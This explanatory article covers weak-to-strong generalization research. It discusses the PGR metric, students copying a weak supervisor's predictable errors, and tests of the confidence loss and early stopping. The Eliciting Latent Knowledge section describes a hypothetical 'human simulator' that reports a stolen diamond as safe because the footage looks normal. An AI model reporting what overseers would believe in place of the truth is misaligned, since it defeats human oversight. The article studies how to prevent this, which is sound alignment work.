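# Whether confidence losses, early stopping and bootstrapping protect a strong model from its supervisor's predictable errors

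## Weak labels, strong students, and predictable versus random errors

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained only on the answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that gave the answers. AI safety researchers study it because they expect future systems to produce work that people can't reliably judge. Developers now steer language models largely by having people rate the models' outputs, then reinforcing the highly rated ones through further training. Someone who cannot follow a million lines of generated code will sometimes approve unsafe code, and training then treats that approval as correct. A model more capable than its raters might learn the task without their mistakes, or it might learn the mistakes too.

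Nobody can yet test how well humans can supervise models that are superhuman across the board. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) proposed a substitute experiment, in which a small model takes the human's place and researchers see what a large model learns from it. The paper also looked at ways to keep the large model from copying the small one's errors. It is less clear whether those methods still help when the errors are easy to predict.

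### The experiment and its score

Burns and colleagues finetune a small pretrained language model, one that has so far only learnt to predict text, on the correct labels for half of a dataset. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels the other half, and its errors become part of these weak labels. A much larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on the weak labels without seeing the correct ones. For comparison, the researchers also finetune a copy of the large model on the correct labels, or ground truth. The accuracy of that copy, called the strong ceiling, is a rough measure of what the large model can do when its labels are correct. The researchers can measure it only because people can already check the answers to the experiment's tasks. People supervising a superhuman system would have no ground truth, so they couldn't measure a ceiling.

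The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of test questions right, the student gets 82%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

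A student can be more accurate than another and still have a lower PGR. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy on their test, to label pictures for two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The other reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 41.5% because its ceiling was much higher, at 74.9%. PGR also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy. If the gap is two points, one point of measurement noise moves PGR by 50 percentage points. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the main experiment on open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly on them.

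### What naive finetuning achieved

Naive finetuning means training the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no remedy for their errors. Burns and colleagues did this with base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results differed a lot across the three kinds of task they tested.

The best results came from natural language processing (NLP) tasks. The researchers turned 22 public datasets, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer. PGR was above 20% even across the widest gaps between supervisor and student, and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Training stopped at the point where the student best matched held-out weak labels, so these figures do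 not quite show how students perform without any safeguard.

On chess puzzles, where the model reads the moves so far and must give the best next move, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the NLP trend. Some students of very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without finetuning.

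The third task was reward modeling for ChatGPT, in which a model predicts which of two replies a human rater preferred. It is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results, with a PGR of roughly 10% and almost never above 20%.

Later work on open models fits this mixed picture. EleutherAI trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that had a performance gap to recover, though its default training loss already included a version of one of the remedies. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, introduced harder tests in chat preference, mathematics and code. Most of its baselines, including training on weak labels, reached a PGR of only about 0.2. On the chat data, a team of AI agents later found methods that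 reached 0.97. This suggests that the student had most of the needed knowledge and that the usual methods failed to draw it out. However, the agents could check their test score without limit, which made it easier to tune a method to that test.

### The human simulator

It is a little odd that naive finetuning works at all, because the student is trained to match the weak labels, and it matches them best by copying their errors too.

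Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this failure in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), two years before the OpenAI experiments. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. One part of the system predicts what will happen in the vault. Another part, the reporter, learns to answer questions about the vault from answers that people have supplied. Two different reporters would fit those answers. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the camera footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the footage looks normal, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

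If people label every training example correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers in training and so have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues worried mainly about this case, in which only the training process's built-in biases determine which reporter it produces. They expected researchers to find ways of removing or tolerating errors in the data. If the labels contain systematic errors, however, the human simulator gets the lower loss, because it reproduces the errors and the direct translator does not. Weak-to-strong experiments start in this harder position because their labels come from a model that is wrong on a sizeable share of the examples.

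Burns and colleagues found signs that students copy their supervisors' mistakes. They measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. With naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that agrees with it only when the supervisor is right can agree at most 70% of the time, so any agreement above that must come from questions both get wrong.

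### Why it matters whether errors are predictable

Some errors are much easier to copy than others, and the training loss shows why. Take a yes/no task. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, charges the student the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the label. Consider one particular input, and let *q* be the probability that the weak label there is "yes". A student that says "yes" with probability *p* has an average loss of

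−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The derivative with respect to *p* is zero at *p* = *q*, where the loss is at its minimum. So with unlimited data and a student flexible enough to fit each input independently, training ends with the student giving the probability of the weak label. The true label does not appear in the loss. If the student must choose one label, it chooses the one the supervisor was more likely to give.

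Suppose the weak labels are wrong 30% of the time and the errors are random. Whether the true answer to a question is "yes" or "no", the label is correct with probability 0.7. A student that learns to predict the more likely label can therefore answer every question correctly, despite its supervisor's errors.

Now suppose that 30% of the labels are still wrong, but they are exactly the labels on the long questions. A student that can tell long questions from short ones gets its lowest loss by answering the long ones wrongly, so its accuracy stays at 70%.

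The formula gives the amount by which a student can lower its loss by copying the supervisor's errors (this calculation and the table below are reasoning from the formula, not published results). A student that knows the true answers and ignores question length can do no better than 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per example, whether the errors are random or fall on long questions. No student can get below that loss when the errors are random, so imitating the supervisor more closely doesn't help, but a student that imitates the long-question errors can reduce its loss to zero.

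The table adds two cases in between. In all four, the weak labels are 70% accurate and the strong ceiling is 100%.

| Where the labels are wrong | Student accuracy | Student-supervisor agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time, at random | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Half the questions are long: 45% wrong on long ones, 15% on short ones | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Always on long questions, which make up 30% of the set | 70% | 100% | 0 |
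| Half the questions are long: 60% wrong on long ones, never on short ones | 50% | 80% | −0.67 |

The second row shows that errors can follow a visible pattern and still do no lasting damage, as long as the labels are right more often than wrong everywhere. In the last row, the student does worse than if it had copied its supervisor exactly. The supervisor gets 40% of the long questions right, but the student learns the majority label and gets none of them right, which leaves it 20 points below its supervisor overall.

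A student generally learns its supervisor's errors wherever it can identify a region of inputs in which the labels are wrong more often than right. These errors are called learnable because the student can predict them from the input, and copying them also lowers its loss on new weakly labeled examples. Random errors are wrong labels that cannot be predicted from the input.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved the reassuring half of this rule. If the chance of a flipped label depends only on the input and stays below one half for every input, then the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. One line of algebra from their noise model shows both halves. Let *t* be the true probability of "yes" for an input, *q* the probability that the noisy label is "yes", and *e* the chance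 of a flip. Then

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*t* − ½)

The answer is unchanged when *e* is below one half, because *q* and *t* then lie on the same side of one half. It reverses when *e* is above one half, because the factor (1 − 2*e*) is then negative.

Menon and colleagues show that the student's excess error on the true labels is at most its excess error on the noisy labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the highest flip rate for any input. The multiplier is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%, 10 at 45%, and 50 at 49%. A student that fits the noisy labels slightly imperfectly may therefore do much worse on the true labels where the supervisor is wrong almost half the time.

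The proof covers the student's answer only when the cutoff between "yes" and "no" is one half. Suppose a safety filter blocks any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. A student fitted to labels with 30% random flips will give even plainly harmless requests a 30% chance of being harmful, so the filter will block everything. Even random errors can therefore cause problems, unless someone knows the flip rate and can correct for it.

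A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a rather poor guide to how good its students will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point for several weak supervisors, using a simplified student that copies some components of their errors and filters out the rest. The best supervisor to learn from depends on what the student filters out, and choosing supervisors by their raw errors alone can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice.

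The general rule depends on which errors a particular student can identify. A finetuned network is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are not random in themselves, and a student with unlimited data and capacity could learn all of them. This fits Burns and colleagues' statement that naive finetuning on infinite data should give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, whereas unlimited data gives a PGR of one when the errors are random. A model's errors are random only relative to a student that can't find the pattern with its features and amount of training, so two students can inherit different errors from the same weak labels. Imitation saliency, Burns and colleagues' term for how readily a student can represent the labels its supervisor would give, could well be higher when the supervisor is human.

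### What the derivation leaves out

Real students don't have unlimited data. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data on the NLP tasks, five on chess and one on reward modeling. A student in that position has to find the pattern in the errors before it can copy it, and rare patterns take longer. In the long-question example the imitator's advantage was 0.61 nats per example. If the errors covered only 1% of the inputs, the same calculation gives 0.056 nats, and the student would need about eleven times as many examples to build up the same total evidence in favour of imitation. (Again this is reasoning, and training by gradient descent isn't literally a weighing of evidence.)

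Some evidence suggests that more data leads the student to imitate its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's lead over its teacher, even when the gap in capability between them was large. The same paper groups earlier theories of why students beat their supervisors according to what they assume: greater student capacity, heavier regularization (constraints that discourage a close fit to the labels), or early stopping. The last two keep the student from fitting the weak labels completely.

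Pretraining has also given the student representations of many tasks, and Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels need only point to something the student can already do. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the supervisor's rough heuristics fit the labels better than the truth does, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong and crediting the point to the researcher Roger Grosse, likewise notes that the real structure of the data could be easier to learn than a labeller's biases.

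How much this prior helps probably depends on its quality. In the synthetic experiments of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student that started at 0.1 on the paper's scale of pretraining quality never passed its supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above passed it quickly. These are toy settings, but the results fit the idea that the student needs to be near the right answer before the labels can help it get there. They also raise a doubt about the 2023 results, because Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their models' pretraining text, written by people, probably included many of the test tasks or close relatives of them. No such text would exist for a superhuman skill, so the student's prior in favour of the truth may be weaker where people most need it.

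Christiano and colleagues had a similar race in mind when they wrote of a "margin of error". If training would favour the honest reporter given perfect data, it should also do so given data with sufficiently few mistakes, and a reporter that needs fewer examples can tolerate a higher error rate. In their illustration, a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The weak supervisors in the OpenAI experiments were wrong far more often than that, and their students still outperformed them. But the students did copy some of the errors, whereas the margin in the illustration is for avoiding imitation altogether.

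The auxiliary confidence loss, bootstrapping and early stopping are all meant to exploit this gap between the ideal imitator and the real student. Burns and colleagues proposed the first two, along with extra finetuning on unlabelled task text, which is meant to make the task more salient to the student. The confidence loss adds a term that trains the student towards its own current hard predictions, giving its prior leanings more weight relative to the labels. Bootstrapping replaces the single step from weak to strong with a chain of increasingly large models, each of which labels data for the next. Early stopping is meant to end training before the student learns too many of the supervisor's errors. It was not one of the paper's proposed methods, but the NLP runs used a version based on agreement with held-out weak labels. Stopping when true accuracy peaks gave better results, but Burns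 and colleagues don't count that as a valid method because it needs the correct labels.

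## How the auxiliary confidence loss works and what it has achieved

In naive finetuning, the student's only training target is the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current answer rounded to "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues hoped this would let the student keep a correct answer when its supervisor gives a wrong one. The loss produced the best NLP results in their 2023 paper, but later tests on smaller open models have found much less benefit.

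### The formula

Keep *p* for the student's probability of "yes", and let *q* be the weak label, which is 0 or 1 if the label is hard and can be anything in between if it is soft. Write CE(*y*, *p*) for the cross-entropy loss given earlier, with *y* as the target. The loss for one example is

(1 − *a*) CE(*q*, *p*) + *a* CE(*h*, *p*)

Here *h* is the student's own prediction converted to a hard label, which is 1 if *p* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight *a* sets how much the student's answer counts relative to the weak label.

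Burns and colleagues capped *a* at 0.75 for their largest students and at 0.5 for the others. *a* started at zero, so that only the weak labels counted, and rose linearly to its cap over the first 20% of training. Because their datasets had equal numbers of each answer, they set the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fell above it, instead of fixing it at one half.

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms collapse into one:

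CE((1 − *a*)*q* + *ah*, *p*)

The student trains in the ordinary way on a target that mixes the weak label with its own answer. Burns and colleagues call this a self-bootstrapping loss, which is unrelated to bootstrapping through a chain of models. They relate it to a 2014 method by Reed and colleagues for learning from noisy labels, and to entropy minimization, a technique for partly labelled data that they trace to Grandvalet and Bengio in 2004. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is one half, so minimizing it pushes predictions towards 0 or 1. Two papers from 2020 had shown that self-training can reduce the bias a student takes over from its supervisor, which gave some reason to expect the loss to help with systematic errors too.

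### What happens to a single answer

The formula is simple enough to work through by hand. (The arithmetic here is reasoning, not a published result, and it takes the threshold to be one half.)

Suppose the weak label is a hard "no" and the student leans towards "yes". Then *q* is 0, *h* is 1, and the mixed target equals the weight *a*. If *a* is 0.75, training moves the student's probability of "yes" towards 0.75, so the student keeps disagreeing with its supervisor. If *a* is 0.5, training moves that probability towards 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. If the probability falls below the threshold, *h* becomes 0, the target drops to 0, and training then moves the student towards its supervisor's answer.

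Soft labels, which the NLP experiments used, make it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, a student that predicts "yes" gets a target of 0.65 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.825 at a weight of 0.75. These targets are lower when the supervisor is more confident in "no", so confident errors are the hardest to avoid learning. It helps if the supervisor is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated in this way.

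Now suppose the true answer is "yes" and the supervisor again gives it 0.3, but the student has already adopted the error and leans to "no". Naive finetuning would take the student to 0.3. The mixed target is 0.15 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.075 at 0.75, so the student ends up more certain of the mistake than its supervisor was. Even a correct label may not correct the student, because a hard "yes" on a similar question gives a target of only 0.25 at a weight of 0.75.

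Under naive finetuning, the student's probability *p* for each input settles at the supervisor's *q*, wherever it starts. Under the confidence loss, *p* can settle at either of two values, (1 − *a*)*q* on the "no" side or (1 − *a*)*q* + *a* on the "yes" side. When both exist, the student moves to the one on the side where it started. The table shows the weight *a* over the course of training for one of the largest students.

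| Weight *a* | Training completed | Target when the student leans "yes" against a hard "no" | Values of *q* for which either answer can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | none |
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.25 | between 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.5 | anything short of 0 or 1 |
| 0.75 | 20% onwards | 0.75 | all |

The loss reinforces whichever answer the student already favors. It does not depend on the true answer, so any information about the truth has to come from the weak labels or from pretraining. The weak labels have most of the influence early on, and the loss may later entrench an error that the student learns during the warm-up.

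In the earlier example, where every long question has the wrong label, a large student that still answers long questions correctly after about 13% of training could continue to do so despite the labels. If it has learned the length rule by then, it would probably keep following it. Consistent with this, nearly all of the confidence loss's average benefit disappeared when Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt, where the student could copy it from the start.

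Locking in the student's answers preserves its disagreements with the supervisor, which helps only if the student is already the more accurate of the two. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 such questions right, the student gets 78, and they agree on 80. Of the 20 disagreements, the student must be right on 14 and the supervisor on 6. Locking in the student's answers keeps those 14 correct answers, but also the student's 6 errors and the 16 errors that both make. This may be why the loss tends to hurt small students, which have less of a lead over their supervisors, or none, when the loss's weight increases.

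Locking in can't be the whole explanation, though. Stopping a naive student when it performs best also preserves a good set of answers, but on the NLP tasks this gained much less than the confidence loss did at its best. A network uses the same weights for every input, so reinforcing its confident answers also changes its answers to similar questions. If the student is mostly right where it is confident, correct answers can spread to questions it was undecided about. A supervisor error with a clear pattern could spread in the same way.

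### What the balanced threshold can correct

The batch threshold does add one piece of outside information, that half of the true answers are "yes". Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" too often and the student has learned this bias, so that all its probabilities of "yes" lie between 0.55 and 0.95. With a threshold of one half, every answer would count as "yes" and the loss would reinforce the bias. The batch threshold falls at the median of the student's own predictions, so the lower half count as "no". If the student still ranks the true "yes" questions above the true "no" questions, the resulting hard answers are correct.

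The threshold cannot correct errors that leave the proportions of "yes" and "no" labels unchanged. If the supervisor is wrong on every long question, and half of those questions have the answer "yes", it produces as many false "yes" labels as false "no" labels, and the overall split is still even.

On an unbalanced task, the right split isn't half and half, and Burns and colleagues say it should come from the weak model's predictions. That would weaken the correction just described, because a supervisor that overuses "yes" would bias the split toward "yes".

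Small batches also make training noisier. A random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset seldom holds exactly 16 questions with the answer "yes". The count is off by 2.2 on average, so even a student with a perfect ranking would get the wrong hard answer on about 7% of examples, and on about 10% in batches of 16 (figures inferred from the binomial distribution). These mistakes are random, so the student can average them out.

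Burns and colleagues report that the balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, but improved results significantly in a few settings. They consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it would be hard to apply when the answers are chess moves or free text.

### Results on the 2023 language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole performance gap even with the smallest supervisors. Burns and colleagues held out their largest model and about half of the NLP tasks during development, so they probably did not simply tune the loss to reach the 80% figure.

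Results varied considerably around the median. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on ground truth. The last exception makes sense if the loss relies on what the student learned in pretraining, since larger students have learned less that is useful for those tasks.

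The auxiliary confidence loss significantly reduced student-supervisor agreement, mainly because students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On yes/no questions, that can happen only if the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors, because questions that both get right count equally towards agreement and accuracy, so the difference depends only on whether the student corrects more errors than it shares. The loss also reduced the further improvement available from better-timed early stopping.

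This is good evidence that the loss reduced imitation in those experiments, but weaker evidence that it can protect a student from errors that are easy to predict. Even without the loss, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, and the loss worked best on these larger students. It may work only on students that are already poor at imitating those errors.

Several simpler explanations for the gain look unlikely. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank adaptation (which restricts how much finetuning can change the model). None of them significantly improved results, so a general restraint on fitting doesn't seem to be enough. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing those labels, especially early in training, but no more accurate, so reducing imitation was not enough by itself. These experiments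 were preliminary and not carefully tuned.

On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried prompting the student with five weakly labeled examples instead of finetuning it. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat naive finetuning, but finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better at drawing out what the student knew.

### Other losses that reward confidence

The most important detail seems to be whether a loss makes the student more confident in its own answer or in its supervisor's. Only greater confidence in its own answer preserves the student's disagreements with the supervisor.

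An entropy penalty uses the student's soft prediction in place of the hard one. Like the confidence loss, it pushes the student further towards the side it is on, but it pushes at different times. Consider the pull on the student's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before the weight *a* is applied. At *p* = 0.51 the hard version pulls with a strength of 0.49 and the entropy version with 0.01. At *p* = 0.9 the figures are 0.10 and 0.20. An undecided student thus gets almost no help from the entropy penalty, and the weak label settles the matter. In the same mixed form as the confidence loss, an entropy penalty can hold a "yes" against a hard "no" only if its weight is above about 0.78. (This too is reasoning from the formulas.)

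Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy loss and a squared loss that rewards predictions far from 0.5. Both helped in preliminary work on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal activations, but in finetuning they generally did worse than the main confidence loss. They also failed when the data was highly unbalanced or when class balancing was left out. EleutherAI also tested an entropy penalty and found no convincing gain over ordinary cross-entropy.

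Burns and colleagues also tried a product loss, whose target is the student's probability multiplied by the supervisor's and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the student gives "yes" 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3, the target is 0.63. Once the student has moved there, the next target is 0.42. The target is always further towards the supervisor's side than the student is, so the student ends up giving the supervisor's answer with high confidence. Using a geometric mean instead of the product moves the student to the supervisor's own probability, as naive finetuning would. In preliminary tests on two tasks, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning but did poorly compared with the confidence loss, and the geometric mean gave no improvement. The product loss needs no comparison across a batch, so it might suit tasks where the model generates text.

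EleutherAI's confidence-window loss trains the student only on examples it is still unsure about, so weak labels can no longer change an answer once the student is confident in it. This should protect the student's correct answers and the errors it has already adopted equally. The loss was also not convincingly better than cross-entropy.

Reverse cross-entropy is a clearer case of confidence in the supervisor's answer. It swaps the two probabilities, which gives −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). This is a straight line in *p*, so it is lowest when the student is certain of "yes" if *q* is above one half, or certain of "no" if *q* is below it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that reverse losses make a student concentrate on its supervisor's confident predictions and ignore the noise in the rest. With GPT-2 models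 on two sets of preference data, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings. They warn that reverse losses may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases, as one would expect when the loss rewards certainty even where the supervisor only leans towards an answer.

These results complicate the explanation that confidence helps a student by letting it disagree with its supervisor's errors. If a student improves when training makes it more certain of its supervisor's answers, some of the benefit may have another source.

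### Replications and later tests

The most direct replication is EleutherAI's, which used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student and a weight of 0.5. Because the researchers processed examples one at a time, they set the threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions. The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. But a paired *t*-test of the average improvement gave *p* = .135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave *p* = .079 (both one-sided). EleutherAI calls this only weak evidence of a positive effect.

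A test that only counted the 16 wins out of 21 would make the evidence look stronger, with *p* = .013 (also calculated here, using a test chosen after seeing the result). This is probably because the five losses were larger than the typical win, so someone using the method on a single new task could not count on a gain.

EleutherAI had little reason to expect a large effect. Using a guess at GPT-4's size, it estimated where its two models would fall on Burns and colleagues' chart, and they fell in a region where the original loss also made little difference. The replication is consistent with the 2023 results but can't confirm the large gains, which came from much bigger student models.

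Yao and colleagues tested the confidence loss with GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, a dataset for choosing the less harmful of two replies, and saw a modest improvement. Replacing the loss's ordinary cross-entropy term with reverse cross-entropy consistently gave better results. They set *a* to 0.2 because they used small batches and wanted to limit the instability that the extra term can cause. By the same arithmetic as before, a student at that weight can keep an answer its supervisor disagrees with only when *q* is between 0.375 and 0.625. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the loss can protect a student from its supervisor's confident errors.

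A newer paper offers some theory. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove an upper limit on the student's average error:

student error ≤ supervisor error − mismatch + student entropy + residual

Error here is the cross-entropy against the truth, and the mismatch is the reverse cross-entropy between student and supervisor. Higher entropy in the student's predictions raises the limit on its error, so a more confident student has a lower limit, other things being equal. Xu and colleagues conclude that lower entropy favours weak-to-strong generalization, and they mention the confidence loss as one method that lowers it. Unlike earlier work, they do not assume that the set of possible students is convex or that it contains the true answer. Their result holds on average over random draws of data and models, so it does not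 guarantee anything about a particular student.

The difficulty is the residual, which is the product of the student's distance from the truth and its distance from the average supervisor that could have produced such a student. The second distance is measured in log-probabilities, which have no lower limit as a probability approaches zero. If a student becomes certain of the right answer everywhere, the residual shrinks to zero. If it becomes certain of wrong answers, its entropy falls just as far, but the residual grows without limit and the inequality no longer guarantees anything. (Both cases are inferred from the formula. Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to prove when the residual vanishes for cross-entropy.) So the theory supports making a student more confident when it is already mostly right, but doesn't show that the confidence loss will produce such a student.

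Xu and colleagues also compared the confidence loss directly with naive finetuning, in what appears to be the most recent such test. They used GPT-2 and Qwen models, again on CAI-Harmless, and on HH-RLHF, where the task is to pick the more helpful reply. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Supervisor → student | Harmlessness: naive | Harmlessness: confidence loss | Helpfulness: naive | Helpfulness: confidence loss |
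|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 Medium | 93.05 | 92.81 | 66.15 | 66.21 |
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 Large | 93.88 | 94.51 | 67.69 | 67.73 |
| GPT-2 Medium → GPT-2 Large | 95.47 | 95.40 | 67.93 | 68.08 |
| Qwen 1.8B → Qwen 7B | 96.45 | 96.40 | 68.45 | 68.80 |
| Qwen 1.8B → Qwen 14B | 96.03 | 95.65 | 66.03 | 67.73 |
| Qwen 7B → Qwen 14B | 96.48 | 96.13 | 67.90 | 69.20 |

The confidence loss did better in one of six pairs on harmlessness and in all six on helpfulness. Most of the differences are tiny. Each test set has 4,000 examples, so a single accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. But averaging over several training runs and comparing models on the same examples reduces the noise somewhat.

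The two gains above one point both went to the largest student, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the task where students made far more mistakes. This agrees with the 2023 finding that large students benefit most. On harmlessness, naive students were already right about 95% of the time, so there was little left to correct. But the 14-billion-parameter student lost a little accuracy there with both supervisors, so using a large student evidently doesn't guarantee a gain.

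The confidence loss was never the best of the five losses compared. In every pair, the best was one of two combinations of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. One adds the two together, and the other uses reverse cross-entropy only where the supervisor is unsure. Xu and colleagues add that the warm-up of the confidence loss needs careful tuning. This is a drawback when no ground truth is available to check which warm-up works best.

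*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025), which trains a model to judge which of two videos looks better, keeps the loss but adapts its weight to the balance between the reliability of the labels and the student's predictions. This is sensible, because a fixed weight treats reliable and unreliable labels alike. But an adaptive weight needs some estimate of reliability, and an estimate based only on the student's confidence would have the same problem with errors the student has adopted.

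*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from a model's internal activations whether a weak label is correct, then uses those predictions to select labels for training. The reason it gives is that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilize a student when the data are unfamiliar to the supervisor, and these are also the labels that the confidence loss is least able to counteract.

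## Early stopping and the order in which a student learns truths and errors

Early stopping ends training sooner without changing the labels or the loss, so it can protect a student only from errors it has not yet learned. If the student learns the task first and its supervisor's errors later, its accuracy peaks partway through training, and stopping near the peak preserves accuracy that further training would reduce. If it learns the errors first, stopping early leaves it with those errors and less knowledge of the task.

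### How copying a supervisor differs from ordinary overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes particular training examples, usually over several passes through the data. Its score on those examples keeps rising while its score on new ones falls, so researchers can detect this by testing the model on labelled examples held out of training.

A student can overfit to its supervisor without memorizing any examples. Each weak label gives some evidence of how the supervisor answers, and a student that learns the supervisor's predictable errors will repeat them on questions it has never seen. Accuracy can therefore fall during the first epoch (the first pass through the data), when every example is still new.

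Burns and colleagues trained their reward models for only one epoch. The student's true accuracy typically rose throughout when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then dropped well before the epoch ended. Memorization may have contributed, because each dialogue in the dataset has several candidate replies and the same reply could appear in more than one comparison. But the NLP tasks showed the same rise and fall.

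This can be consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones do. A large student may far outperform its supervisor, lose part of that lead, and still finish with fewer copied errors than a small student that never had much of a lead.

### What the two stopping rules gained

On the NLP tasks, Burns and colleagues by default kept the version of the student that best matched held-out weak labels (weak-label stopping). They did not stop early on chess or reward modeling. Ground-truth stopping keeps the version with the highest true accuracy, so its gains show how much perfect timing would help. The table gives the approximate gains in percentage points of PGR.

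| Task | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | End of training | 5 |
| NLP | End of training | 15 |
| NLP | Weak-label stopping | 10 |
| NLP, large gaps, naive finetuning | Weak-label stopping | 15 |
| NLP, large gaps, confidence loss | Weak-label stopping | 5 |

Subtracting the third row from the second suggests that stopping based on weak labels added about 5 points over training to the end, though this is a rough calculation from rounded figures. About two thirds of the benefit of perfect timing was therefore unavailable to a rule that uses only weak labels.

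The ground-truth figures are probably a little too high because, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, picking the best of several noisy measurements overstates the peak. Suppose a researcher measures accuracy ten times during training, each time with an independent error of about half a percentage point. Even if true accuracy never changes, the best of the ten measurements will be 0.77 points too high on average. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds almost 8 points of PGR. The real effect should be smaller, because all the measurements use the same test questions and share much of their error, but it still makes the 5 points for reward modeling less reliable.

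On that task, stopping at the best moment added to the benefit of first finetuning the student on the dialogue text without preference labels. Together they raised PGR to roughly 30–40%, against about 10% for naive finetuning. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues also averaged the student's weights over the course of training, which mixes in earlier versions of the student without anyone having to choose a stopping point, but they saw no improvement.

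### Why held-out weak labels cannot reveal a learnable error

Holding out some of the weak labels works against memorization because memorizing a training label doesn't help the student predict the label of a new example. But a learnable error also appears in the held-out labels, so the student matches those labels better when it learns the error.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels every long question and a random 10% of the short ones. If long questions make up 20% of the set, the supervisor's accuracy is 72%. Suppose also that the strong ceiling is 100%. The student passes through four stages.

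| What the student has learned | True accuracy | Match with held-out weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the task: right on 80% of long and short questions alike | 80% | 63% | 0.29 |
| The whole task | 100% | 72% | 1 |
| The task, and to answer long questions wrongly | 80% | 92% | 0.29 |
| The same, plus some memorized random errors that make it miss 5% of new short questions | 76% | 89% | 0.14 |

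Weak-label stopping picks the third stage. It avoids the fourth, where memorization has begun to hurt, but it also rejects the second, where the student is perfect, because that student disagrees with the supervisor on every long question. Ground-truth stopping picks the second stage.

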